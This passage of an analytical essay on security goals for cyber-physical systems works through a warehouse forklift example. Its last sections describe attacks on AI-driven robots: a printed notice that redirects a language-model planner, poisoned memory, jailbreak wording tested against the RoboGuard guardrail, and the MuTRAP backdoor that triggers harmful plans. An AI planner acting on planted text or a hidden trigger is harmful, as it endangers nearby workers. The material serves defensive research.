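The number of sensors alone does not determine how many corrupted ones a system can tolerate if the sensors measure different things. Suppose the forklift has one position sensor and two speed sensors, and the attacker adds 60 cm to every position reading. The speed readings still match each other and the changes in position, so no comparison reveals the error. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of corrupted sensors, but "almost all" refers to all possible choices of the numbers in the matrices, and real sensors are less varied. This forklift is an exception because its speed sensors have a zero in C where position would appear.

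The result makes no assumption about the size or probability of false readings, which is useful against an attacker. It assumes that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same during the calculation. It also guarantees exact recovery only without measurement noise, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out. If the attacker can also corrupt actuators, the requirement is stricter. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that, with up to r corrupted actuators, the remaining sensors must still reveal the state when any 2r actuator inputs are unknown.

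Fawzi and colleagues also found that if a controller can stabilise a linear system despite corrupted sensors, then it is also possible to recover the system's state despite the corruption. This supports Krotofil's claim that control depends on observation, at least for linear systems.

### Attacks with old readings

An attacker may be able to mislead a controller by blocking a sensor's messages, without creating false data. Many industrial controllers keep using the last reading they received until a new one arrives. Krotofil tested this attack on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, assuming that authentication codes prevented the attacker from altering messages. Each simulation covered 72 hours, with natural variation in the material entering the reactor, and she averaged the results over 50 runs.

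The effect of freezing a sensor reading depended heavily on when the attack began. Freezing the reactor's pressure reading for ten hours sometimes caused a safety shutdown, but it had almost no effect when the frozen value was close to normal. When the attack froze each reading at its most damaging value in the run, the plant shut down after 39 minutes for reactor temperature, which was frozen at its peak, and after about 12 hours for the flow out of a separator.

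A real attacker can't look ahead to find the worst value. Krotofil therefore tried a rule from the "secretary problem", a mathematical puzzle about when to stop interviewing candidates. The attacker watches the readings for a while, notes the most extreme one, and freezes the next reading that exceeds it. With a short watching period, the attack began after 9.6 hours on average, and the attacker failed to find a suitable value only 3.4% of the time. With a longer period, the attacker found more extreme values but failed 38% of the time. With the short period, freezing the reactor temperature reading shut the plant down in 42 minutes, almost as fast as with perfect foresight. Freezing the reading for the liquid level in another part of the plant took 13 hours to shut it down, compared with 6.4 hours with perfect foresight.

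Freezing a valve usually did less damage than freezing a sensor. When Krotofil froze one feed valve in a low position for ten hours, the plant withstood the attack and recovered about five hours later. When she froze that valve's flow sensor at a high reading, the controller kept closing the valve to correct a surplus that did not exist, and the plant shut down after about three hours.

Frozen readings have also caused trouble outside simulations, as in a disturbance on the European electricity grid. On 9 January 2019, a communication line between an Austrian and a German substation failed. A German control centre kept using the last reading, an export of 723 MW to Austria, even after falling wind production had turned the real flow into an import of up to 330 MW. The equipment sent new values only when they changed, so the lack of new values did not look like a fault. The resulting error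 of up to about 1,000 MW was one of the main causes of the disturbance on 10 January, when the grid's frequency briefly deviated further from normal than at any time since 2006.

These cases show that intact messages are not enough to keep a process under control. They are weaker evidence against the triad as a whole, because blocking messages is an attack on availability. If the forklift's scanner last reported six metres of clear floor, and the controller keeps relying on that reading, the forklift can cover that distance in three seconds. A deadline for each reading would catch the problem. Krotofil's experiments also show that the right deadline, and the harm from missing it, depend on the state of the process.

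### Detecting a spoofed sensor

Krotofil also tested whether the physical process could reveal a spoofed sensor. The simulated attacker opened a valve to lower the reactor's pressure while sending the operators a convincing imitation of the normal pressure signal. The imitation combined noise and slower movements learned from the real signal. The two programs that produce it take up about 400 and 700 bytes, small enough to fit inside a modern sensor.

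The pressure reading normally rose and fell with two other measurements (correlation about 0.95). The attacker's imitation looked normal by itself but did not follow the other two. Krotofil detected the mismatch by measuring how disordered the correlations became over successive 45-minute periods. In a group with a weaker correlation, about 0.85, this method did not clearly reveal the attack, but a sliding 12-hour window did after a delay. It also worked when the attacker imitated every signal in a group separately, because the imitations didn't move together.

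The method failed when an attacker could use the same faked signal for several similar sensors. It could also raise false alarms, because some sensors' readings moved together only under certain conditions. Krotofil recommends grouping different types of sensors, preferably on separate communication lines, so that an attacker cannot falsify the whole group from one place.

Twelve hours may be acceptable for a slow change in a chemical plant, but a forklift can hit someone within a second. It would need much quicker checks, such as comparing its wheel speed with its changing distance to a fixed wall. Krotofil also describes physical watermarking, a technique from Mo and colleagues in which the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks whether the sensors show their effects. A forklift could vary its speed very slightly, and a recording of yesterday's readings would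 not contain the same variations.

### Robots, certification and the triad's reply

Most of this mathematics assumes a linear system, but a forklift that turns is not linear, because the effect of driving forward depends on the direction it faces. Engineers can use a linear approximation, but it is accurate only near the conditions for which they made it. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the 2q condition to differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems whose state and inputs engineers can calculate from certain outputs and how they change. This extension still needs a good model of the machine. A robot that uses a learned model to turn camera images into actions has no simple matrix C linking its surroundings to millions of pixels.

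If the state includes the people in the warehouse, the system is neither fully observable nor fully controllable, even when nobody is attacking it. The forklift's safety depends on where workers are, but its sensors can't detect a worker behind a rack, and it has no command that moves a worker out of the way.

The properties are also hard to certify. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that checking the 2q condition means testing many combinations of sensors. In the worst case, the straightforward method that Fawzi and colleagues describe requires a calculation for every subset of sensors, or about a million calculations for 20 sensors. They thought a much faster general method was very unlikely. Operability is even harder to certify because somebody must first decide what level of operation is acceptable.

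Engineers can still apply this view to a forklift even if they cannot prove that it is observable in every situation. Krotofil suggests asking whether the sensors measure the right things in the right places to reveal an attack, and whether operators would have another way to control the process if they lost an actuator. She also cites a proposal by Barreto and colleagues to rank actuators by how much of the process an attacker could manipulate through them, and to spend more on protecting the highest-ranked ones.

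Defenders of the triad can answer that veracity is just the integrity of data at their source. The broader definition of integrity that Cardenas, Amin and Sastry proposed already covers spoofed sensors. Krotofil uses "integrity" more narrowly, to mean that no one has altered the data in transit or storage, and "veracity" to mean that the data were true from the start. The dispute is partly about words, but a company that adopts the narrower meaning of integrity may overlook spoofing. Defenders of the triad who agree that integrity also requires checks against the physical world have accepted the most important part of Krotofil's argument.

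Controllability and observability also depend on the older security properties. Kalman's definition of controllability requires that a suitable input exists but doesn't specify who can give it. A forklift under an intruder's full control is therefore controllable in this sense. Krotofil assumes in discussing the Kemuri case that the staff should have control and the intruders should not, so security still needs rules about authorisation.

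Controllability also doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. A forklift parked in its bay and a forklift pressed against a worker are both states that a suitable input can reach. Krotofil considers it particularly desirable that operators can always bring a system to a safe state, but engineers have to know what can injure someone before they can know which states are safe.

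## The view that goals should start from the harm to be prevented

Safety engineers usually start with an outcome to prevent, such as a forklift crushing a worker, and work back to the design of the machine. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed that security specialists do the same. They wanted to shift the analysis from threats, meaning attackers and their techniques, to the system features that let an attack lead to a loss.

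This view appeals to designers because it concentrates on what they can control. The company that owns the forklift can't choose who attacks it or foresee every technique, but it can decide how fast the forklift drives, what the controller does when the scanner stops detecting obstacles, and which computers may change the braking distance. The list of losses is also much shorter than the list of threats. A dozen attacks, a worn cable and a careless technician could all cause the forklift to hit someone. A measure that prevents the collision may work against all of these causes, as well as attacks nobody has thought of.

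Intent also matters less, since the worker's injury is the same whether or not someone blinded the scanner on purpose. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) therefore proposes one definition that covers safety and security, and wants security to mean more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. Integrity and availability are still useful on this view, but as means of preventing a loss.

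### STPA-Sec applied to the forklift

Young and Leveson's method, STPA-Sec, adds attacks to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's technique for finding hazards. Older techniques mostly focused on parts that might fail. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), STPA addresses the many accidents that now come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly.

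For the forklift, the analysis could start with one loss, a person being injured or killed. One hazard that could lead to this loss is the forklift being closer to a person than its stopping distance. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. The supervisor and a dispatching computer give the controller its tasks, the controller commands the motor and brake, and the scanner reports what is ahead.

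Next, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard. Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, list the four ways that the method considers. For the forklift's brake command, they might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it. | A person is 1.5 metres ahead and the forklift keeps driving. |
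| The controller gives it when it is dangerous. | The forklift brakes hard with a heavy load raised, and the load falls on someone. |
| It comes too early or too late. | The brake engages 0.5 seconds after the scanner detects a person, instead of within 0.25 seconds. |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon. | The controller releases the brake after half a second, while the forklift is still moving at 1 m/s. |

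The falling load is a second hazard, which the analyst would add to the list and examine in the same way.

The analyst looks for causes, including attacks, only at this stage. The brake command might be late because the computer is slow or because an intruder has flooded the network. The controller might fail to brake because a false scanner reading, deliberate or accidental, shows a clear aisle. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) used prompts to find deliberate causes, including tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and intentional congestion of the feedback path.

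The result is a design constraint. When the scanner detects a person within 1.5 metres, the brake must engage within 0.25 seconds and stay on until the forklift has stopped. No message, login or change of settings may delay or cancel the braking. Engineers can test whether the forklift meets this constraint, and if they find that an intruder could delay the brake by up to 0.5 seconds in total, they can lower the forklift's top speed to about 1.6 m/s, at which it still stops within 1.5 metres.

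Sahay and colleagues applied the method to a model of a ship's ballast system, which pumps water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced. They listed more than a dozen ways the command to start the pump could be unsafe. In one, the engine controller receives wrong values from the bridge and passes them to the pump. Every component works as designed, but the wrong water level can damage or sink the ship.

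### Removing the worst outcome by physical design

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a related method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that if a skilled and determined adversary targets a critical system, the network "can and will be penetrated". The team therefore asks what is the worst thing an intruder could do once inside, and how engineers could prevent it.

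The method has four phases. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) covers the ranking of consequences. In the next two phases, the team works out how an attacker could carry out the sabotage. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) covers mitigations and protections. In *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021), the laboratory promises engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls". Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes engineering changes that may limit or eliminate a consequence deterministically, meaning without relying on anyone to detect the attack.

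For example, the company could gear the motor so that the forklift cannot drive faster than 1 m/s. The forklift would then have 1.25 seconds instead of 0.25 to respond to a person 1.5 metres ahead. If an intruder disabled the brake, the forklift would hit the person with a quarter of the energy it has at 2 m/s. A steel barrier between the forklifts' lane and the footpath would prevent the collision whatever the software did.

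The slower forklift takes twice as long over each journey, and the barrier doesn't protect workers who have to enter the aisle to pick goods. To protect them, the company still needs constraints on the brake command. STPA-Sec is good at finding these constraints, but it doesn't specify how to enforce them, so engineers may choose software that an intruder can change. The Idaho method helps correct this by favouring protections that an intruder can't reach through the network.

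The laboratory calls the process "a considerable undertaking" and reserves its Tier 1 projects for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. A warehouse company would probably have to use the idea without following the full procedure.

### Three requirements for an industrial robot

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, started from what a factory robot has to do and asked how attackers could prevent it. They set three requirements:

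- Accuracy means that the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within acceptable margins of error.
- Safety means that operators get enough correct information to make safe decisions, and that emergency procedures are available to them and work quickly and safely.
- Integrity means that the controller minimises the risk of bad control logic damaging the robot's own parts. The word refers here to the physical condition of the machine, unlike in the triad, where it refers to data.

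They then described five classes of attack and the requirements that each violates:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Requirements violated |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Settings that govern how the arm moves and brakes | All three |
| Calibration tampering | Corrections for known errors in the arm's position measurements | All three |
| Production logic tampering | The program for the robot's task | All three |
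| Robot state alteration | The robot's real state, such as its operating mode, without the operator noticing | All three |
| Alteration of the state the user perceives | Only what the operator sees | Safety |

A single change can violate several requirements because the same settings govern all of the arm's movements. If the control loop is badly tuned, the arm may reach the right position too slowly, which spoils the work, or overshoot, which can strain the arm or hit someone. An attack that makes the display falsely show the motors as off does not change the robot's movements, but an operator who believes the display may step within the arm's reach.

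Quarta and colleagues tested some of these attacks on an ABB robot arm that can carry 6 kg. After taking over its controller, they altered one setting for one joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The arm strayed from its normal path by less than 2 mm, which can ruin a workpiece in some jobs. They also made the handheld control unit show that the robot was in manual mode with its motors off while it was actually in automatic mode with its motors on.

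They prepared an attack meant to damage the robot but did not run it, because of the cost and the safety rules. Instead, a technician who normally operated the robot looked at the altered settings and confirmed that they would be destructive. The evidence for accuracy is therefore a measurement, while the evidence for physical damage is an expert's judgment and an analysis of the software. The robot worked in a cage during the safety test, so nobody was at risk. ABB fixed or mitigated the weaknesses the researchers found.

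Quarta and colleagues also sent a survey to 50 robotics specialists and received 20 replies, more from universities than from industry. Of the 17 who answered the question, 8 considered cyberattacks on robots a realistic threat. Asked about the consequences, 7 respondents mentioned physical safety and 4 mentioned lost production, but only 1 mentioned small defects in the product. Fifteen of 17 said nobody had ever audited the network that controlled their robots. They acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistically significant results.

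### Why a tiny defect is a harm

The respondents may have paid too little attention to defects. A 2 mm error injures nobody in the factory, and the robot appears to work normally. But Quarta and colleagues point out that a small change in how a robot welds could weaken a car body, with possibly tragic results for the car's passengers.

The concept of a hazard in safety engineering explains why this sabotage counts as harm before any accident. A car with a weak weld is dangerous from the day it leaves the factory, even though an injury would also require a crash. Delay in finding the fault makes the sabotage worse in one respect, because dangerous cars accumulate until somebody notices. If the robot welds 400 car bodies a day and inspectors find the fault after 15 working days, the manufacturer has 6,000 suspect cars to trace. It also has to pay for the recall and may lose customers, even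 if nobody is hurt.

The forklift could cause similar harm without making anything. An intruder might make it set down pallets of bicycle helmets hard enough to crack the linings but not the shells. The warehouse would then ship helmets that look new but do not protect their wearers.

The attacker in these cases has changed settings without permission, which a defender of the triad can rightly call a breach of integrity. But the breach alone doesn't show how much it matters. An error of 2 mm is harmless when a robot stacks boxes but may be disastrous when it machines an engine part. To decide which settings deserve the most protection, the manufacturer has to know what the product is for.

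### Who chooses the losses

The method depends on a list of losses, and analysts disagree about what belongs on it. Torkildson and colleagues, who studied an autonomous boat, listed collision, fire or explosion, sinking, loss of cargo, loss of mission objectives and loss of information. Sahay and colleagues listed late or missing shipments, death or injury of passengers or crew, wrong deliveries, damage to the ship, damage to the cargo and loss of reputation. Harm to people is a separate item on the second list but appears explicitly on the first only as a kind of collision. Stolen information is a loss only on the first list.

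Quarta and colleagues' three requirements also have a gap. By the researchers' account, an attacker who keeps the robot still by repeatedly triggering its protective stop violates none of them. Yet they include halting a plant among attackers' goals, and they quote a robot manufacturer's estimate that unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute.

Leaving a loss off the list is serious because the later steps examine only what could lead to a listed loss. But a short list is easy for others to check. A warehouse manager who knows nothing about network protocols can see that "a worker is injured" is missing. Each constraint also traces back to a loss, so the company can see what protection it gives up by dropping one. Some industries narrow the choice of losses further. Carmakers use standard impact ratings, and medical regulators judge harm to patients.

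Torkildson and colleagues quote a different worry, raised by Eames and Moffett in 1999, that merging safety and security could reduce developers' understanding of the system and hide the conflicts the merger was meant to resolve. STPA-Sec does not remove this risk. If analysts leave lost production off their list of losses to prevent, they may not notice that a saboteur could exploit a rule that the brake must always obey a stop command.

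### Whether worst cases crowd out common ones

Ladkin thought analysts should not try to guess how likely an attack is, and starting from consequences means they don't have to. Pentikäinen, Malm and Heikkilä take a similar view of probability in *Cybersecurity in Autonomous Machine Systems Development*, a report for the Finnish research centre VTT, but they add that the consequences of an attack are also hard to estimate.

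If an analysis doesn't consider probabilities, a rare catastrophe can take up attention that a frequent nuisance deserves. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to machines that learn by trial and error, describes the original as a worst-case method. Torkildson and colleagues found that STPA-Sec mainly produces a list of possible problems and does not rate them. A company that protected only against its worst case might neglect ransomware that stops its dispatching computer. An analysis concerned only with sinking ships could have missed the malicious software that disabled the shipping company Maersk's IT systems for weeks in 2017, causing damage that Sahay and colleagues estimated at $300 million.

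The simplest remedy is to add ordinary losses to the list, as Sahay and colleagues did with late shipments. Torkildson and colleagues suggest a second remedy, using STPA-Sec to find the hazards and another method to rank them. Both seem sensible, although the second brings back some of the guesswork about likelihood that starting from harm was meant to avoid.

### Which computer to protect

A technician cannot work out which password to change just from knowing that the forklift must not hit anyone. Analysts using STPA-Sec narrow the search by tracing each unsafe command back through the control structure, but an attacker can also use equipment that has no part in control. For example, the forklift might have a mobile-phone modem that sends maintenance data to the manufacturer. An intruder might enter through the modem, but an analyst could easily leave it off the diagram because it gives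 no commands.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, found evidence of this weakness when they analysed the same boat again. They combined STPA-Sec with five other techniques and counted the additional threats or vulnerabilities that each revealed:

| Technique added to STPA-Sec | Additional findings |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagrams, which show where data travel and are stored | 5 |
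| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps | 1 |
| Business process diagrams | 1 |
| A model of the social relations around the system | 0 |

Most of the five threats from the data flow diagrams involved missing encryption between components. When the analysts drew the data flows before looking for unsafe commands, they also noticed links such as the boat's 4G connection and identified more communications whose compromise could lead to an unsafe command. They recommend examining data flows both before and after the safety analysis.

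The numbers are small and come from one boat, but they are consistent with earlier criticism. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that the original method gave too little guidance on deliberate causes, left out data exchanges with no direct connection to control, and did not cover confidentiality. Software support is also uneven. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that three of the available tools for this kind of analysis cover device failures but not malicious attacks.

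### Comparisons with threat-based methods

Torkildson and colleagues' 2018 study compared STPA-Sec with two other methods, FMVEA and CHASSIS, on a three-metre model cargo ship that an operator still steered remotely. FMVEA examines how each component of a system could fail or be attacked, while CHASSIS starts from the ways people use the system.

STPA-Sec found more hazards involving several components or people, such as an operator setting a route while the dock was busy dispatching other ships. FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a jammed wireless link. STPA-Sec could miss weaknesses unrelated to control, such as poor encryption of stored data. It also took the most time. The hours listed for each activity add up to roughly 105 for STPA-Sec, 82.5 for CHASSIS and 55 for FMVEA. The team used FMVEA first, and growing familiarity with the boat should have made the later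 analyses faster, so the order cannot easily explain why they took longer. But this was a case study by one team, without a total count of the hazards each method found.

Supporters of STPA can cite better results for the effort in other settings. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a service. Finding these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned reliability, and important defects are easier to recognise after the incidents have happened.

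Another comparison addresses the concern that analysts who start from losses will overlook known attacks. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) compared its results with an earlier threat-based analysis of how an attacker could replace the software in a car. All ten attack methods in the earlier analysis had at least one similar scenario in the new one. This is encouraging, but the new approach's developers did the matching themselves and already knew the ten attacks.

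The closest thing to a controlled test examined the general principle rather than STPA-Sec itself. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* compared two ways of using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, in two industrial case studies. Some participants analyzed the whole system, while others concentrated on its critical parts. Both groups found the same number of threats in the time available, but the second found twice as many high-priority ones and fewer of medium and low priority. This gives some support to the concern that focusing on serious cases causes analysts to miss lesser ones. For a machine that can kill someone, missing some lesser threats is probably acceptable if analysts find more of the serious ones.

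None of these studies measured whether machines designed this way suffer fewer successful attacks or injure fewer people. In *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design*, Span (2025) develops another method that starts from losses and acknowledges a lack of long-term operational data showing that such methods increase security. The rival views also lack this evidence, and the case for starting from harm still rests mainly on its logic.

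This approach is harder to apply to machines that learn. Torkildson and colleagues thought that none of their three methods would be sufficient for a highly intelligent system that keeps learning, partly because people cannot easily review how it works. The forklift must stop for a worker whether programmers wrote its controller or trained it on examples, so the loss, the hazard and the constraint stay the same. But in the last step of the analysis, engineers must work out why the controller might fail to brake, and they may not be able to do that for a trained controller.

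## The view that AI-driven robots need limits on who and what may command action

Engineers may not be able to work out why a trained controller would fail to brake, but they can still restrict what its outputs can do. Supporters of the fourth view consider this restriction a security goal. They want to control physical authority in embodied agents (robots with learned AI models). Physical authority is the power of a person, message or model output to cause physical action.

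Suppose the company gives the forklift a language model to plan its routes and a camera so the model can read its surroundings. The dispatcher asks it to take a pallet to bay 14. On the way, it passes a printed notice saying that trucks may use the pedestrian lane. The camera works, the model reads the words correctly, and nobody has altered any data or forged a message. The reading also has veracity, since the notice does say that. But if the model then plans a route down the pedestrian lane, the forklift is following a notice printed by someone who has no authority over it.

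### How text came to move machines

Older robots accept a narrow range of inputs, mainly structured goals, sensor readings and a fixed set of commands. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, describe how learned models have widened that range:

- Language models break a task into steps, write code and call the robot's functions.
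- Vision-language models connect what a camera sees with a goal stated in words.
- Vision-language-action models go directly from images and instructions to movements, sometimes without producing a plan that a person could read.

An AI-driven robot may use text in the scene, retrieved documents, records of earlier tasks and messages from other robots. This material would just be content in a chatbot, but in a robot's control loop it "can acquire physical authority", as Liu and colleagues put it. An attacker may then not need to break into the motor controller, because influencing an input the model relies on can be enough.

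The forklift might look up how to handle a pallet and retrieve the manual for a faster truck. Or an attacker might spoof another forklift's scanner, causing that forklift to report that aisle 6 is empty. The manual is accurate and the message comes from a genuine forklift, but neither is a good reason for the first forklift to speed up.

A malicious instruction often loses its effect when the conversation ends, but it can do harm for longer if a robot saves it as experience and retrieves it during many later tasks.

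### Separating the entry point from the consequence

Liu and colleagues describe the operation of such a robot as a chain:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

The inputs are the user's task (u), memory and retrieved information (m) and what the sensors observe (o). The robot uses these to build a picture of the world (s), reason about it internally (h), make a plan (p) and turn the plan into executable actions (a). The actions change the robot's state (r) and then the physical world (x), which the sensors observe again. This is the familiar control loop with more stages between measurement and movement, though some models merge several of these stages.

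The survey records four things about an attack: the first trust boundary it crosses, the technique, the path through later stages, and the final effect. A trust boundary is a point where information enters a part of the system with more power over decisions or movement. The notice crosses its first boundary when the model treats text in the surroundings as permission. It then affects the plan and the drive command, and the final effect is that a forklift drives among pedestrians.

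Recording the entry point separately is useful because the same collision can need different defences depending on how the attack got in. If an attacker distorts the camera image so that the model fails to detect a person, more robust perception may help. It would not help against the notice, because that attack works when the robot reads the text correctly. A filter for malicious language might not help either, because the notice is polite and might be appropriate in another warehouse.

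Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve entry points. By 15 August 2026 they had collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and they could assign each record to more than one part of the system. These are some of their counts:

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action interfaces, such as code, function calls and movement commands | 29 | 46 |
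| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Signs and other meaningful content in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Most defences apply shortly before the robot moves. A last check there is sensible because it can catch a dangerous movement whatever went wrong earlier, but a check on the next movement can't detect that somebody has corrupted the robot's memory. The survey warns against reading its counts as a ranking of danger, because they measure how much researchers have studied each part. Perception and action are relatively easy to test with numbers, which partly explains why they have the highest counts.

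### Limits on what each source may change

Liu and colleagues propose that robots keep a record with each piece of information of where it came from, who supplied it and when, what shows that it is intact, and what it may influence. They also want people to delegate authority explicitly, so that a source has only the powers that somebody has given it. For the forklift, the rules might look like this:

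- The dispatcher may set a destination but may not raise the speed limit near people.
- A sign may make the forklift slow down or stop but may not open a new route.
- A retrieved manual may supply the weight of a pallet but may not start the motor.
- Another forklift may report that an aisle is empty, but this one must check with its own scanner before relying on the report.

The rule for signs is deliberately asymmetric, for the same reason that the forklift should obey a stop command with a damaged signature. It also has the same drawback, since a prankster could halt the warehouse by printing a sign. Researchers have shown that safety-related messages can make robots controlled by language models repeatedly stop or refuse to work.

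Third, they propose separating the planner from the executor. The model may suggest an action, but a different component decides whether the robot carries it out. The two have to be independent in practice, because one attack can mislead both if they use the same model or the same false map of the warehouse. Similarly, an attacker who controls a shared computer can disable both the forklift's scanner and its bumper.

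Records of where information came from are harder to use once a language model has read it. The model combines the dispatcher's request, the sign and the manual into one plan, and engineers may be unable to tell which of them caused a particular turn. If the executor rejects every plan that a sign might have influenced, the forklift can't move once the model has read a sign, but if the executor ignores that influence, signs can command the forklift again.

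A practical compromise is to check the plan against what the dispatcher authorised, without trying to control everything that influenced the plan. The executor would let the forklift go to bay 14 only by the permitted lanes and at no more than 2 m/s. A sign could still affect which of two permitted aisles the forklift took, but it could not send the forklift among pedestrians.

### A broader goal

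In their survey, Feng and colleagues set a wider aim. They want a robot to remain "controllable, interpretable, recoverable, and aligned" in the face of random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and badly specified models. They also suggest how to measure each property:

| Property | Meaning | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The robot's actions stay within bounds in every state it can reach. | How often it satisfies mathematical safety limits, and how fast its hardware interlocks respond |
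| Interpretable | People can understand the reasons for its decisions. | Whether engineers can trace an action back to the inputs behind it |
| Recoverable | It can detect, isolate and compensate for faults while running. | How often and how quickly its fallback routines work after engineers introduce faults |
| Aligned | Its behaviour agrees with human intent. | How often it completes tasks under constraints that reflect human interests |

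"Controllable" is stricter here than in Krotofil's sense, which doesn't rule out harmful states.

The broader goal covers failures that rules about authority would miss. An authorised dispatcher might ask for a fast delivery, and the model might plan for the forklift to take a corner at full speed with its load raised. The forklift could tip over even though nobody exceeded their authority. Feng and colleagues therefore want robots to check proposed actions against physical constraints as well as the meaning of the instruction.

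However, "human intent" doesn't specify whose intent matters. A forklift that does what an intruder wants still follows human intent, so a security goal also has to specify whose instructions count. The two surveys overlap most on interpretability, because engineers who want to trace an action to its inputs need the records of origin that Liu and colleagues propose.

### Agreement is not action

People often test language models by asking for something harmful and counting how often the model agrees. For a robot, that count overstates the physical risk, because the model must also produce a plan that achieves the harmful goal and the robot must be able to carry it out. A plan may fail because the robot can't reach the object, lacks the skill, or starts from the wrong position, or because a collision check stops it.

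Liu and colleagues recommend reporting two success rates:

planning success = tests with a plan that meets the attacker's goal / all tests

execution success = tests that end in the physical state the attacker wanted / all tests

Suppose researchers make 100 harmful requests to the forklift. The model might agree to 80 (an 80% agreement rate), produce a suitable plan for 60 (60% planning success) and cause the intended harm in 15 (15% execution success). Execution success is the closest of the three to the risk on the warehouse floor, although it depends on who was standing where during the tests.

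Counting how often a model agrees to harmful requests can also understate the risk. A model may describe a movement in harmless terms while sending the wrong coordinates or speed to the motors. A request with no harmful words can also be dangerous in some situations, such as an order to reverse a truck when someone is standing behind it.

### RoboGuard

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard called RoboGuard that separates planning from permission. A designer writes general rules in advance. In the experiments, the rules required the robot to respect privacy, cause no physical harm to anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

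While the robot works, a second language model uses the robot's current map of places, objects and people to turn these rules into precise constraints, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. This second model does not receive users' instructions. A conventional program then checks the planned actions against the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner and tried to make it cause seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including knocking a shelf onto a bystander, hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit. They tested ten wordings of each request in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per type of attack. The planner refused nearly all the plain requests, and 1.3% succeeded.

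RoboGuard cut the success rate of an automated attack that searched for more persuasive wording from 92.3% to 2.3%, or from about 194 of 210 trials to about 5. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and the robot's map, the rate was 5.2%, or about 11 trials. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. The robot still completed all the safe tasks in both settings, although there were only ten.

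These are strong results for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the planner being safe. The remaining failures came from the second model, which sometimes wrote the wrong constraints or missed one. Some trials, for instance, required it to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the conventional program always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, but their proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are right. When they stopped the second model from reasoning step by step before writing the constraints, the attack's success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

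RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, the researchers told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it from driving towards them. If an attacker had kept the person off the map, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint. Liu and colleagues write that a robot that rejects malicious instructions "but fully trusts forged state remains insecure". Limits on authority therefore depend on the observability that Krotofil wants.

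The experiments tested limits on what a robot may do, regardless of who asks. RoboGuard would block a request to hit someone whether it came from the owner or an intruder, and it doesn't check whether a harmless order came from the right person. The experiments are better evidence for separating the planner from the executor than for recording where orders come from.

### MuTRAP and PROTEA

A planner can also be dangerous because someone tampered with it before the company bought it. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) gave a robot's planner a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates only when a particular trigger appears in an instruction. The planner still did well on ordinary household tasks in simulation, but with one of the triggers, it produced the intended harmful plan every time.

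Patel (2026) reports in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the team also demonstrated the attack on a real robot, which was supposed to cut a plastic apple but made the cutting motion on a model hand. The researchers had compromised the model themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that ordinary robots would behave this way, but it illustrates why a company shouldn't rely on normal task tests when it buys a planner trained by someone else.

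An overlapping team developed a defence, which Binghamton University publicised alongside the attack in October 2026. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to judge a plan one step at a time. The judge receives only the objects relevant to the plan and a record of what earlier steps have changed. This is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is usually harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it.

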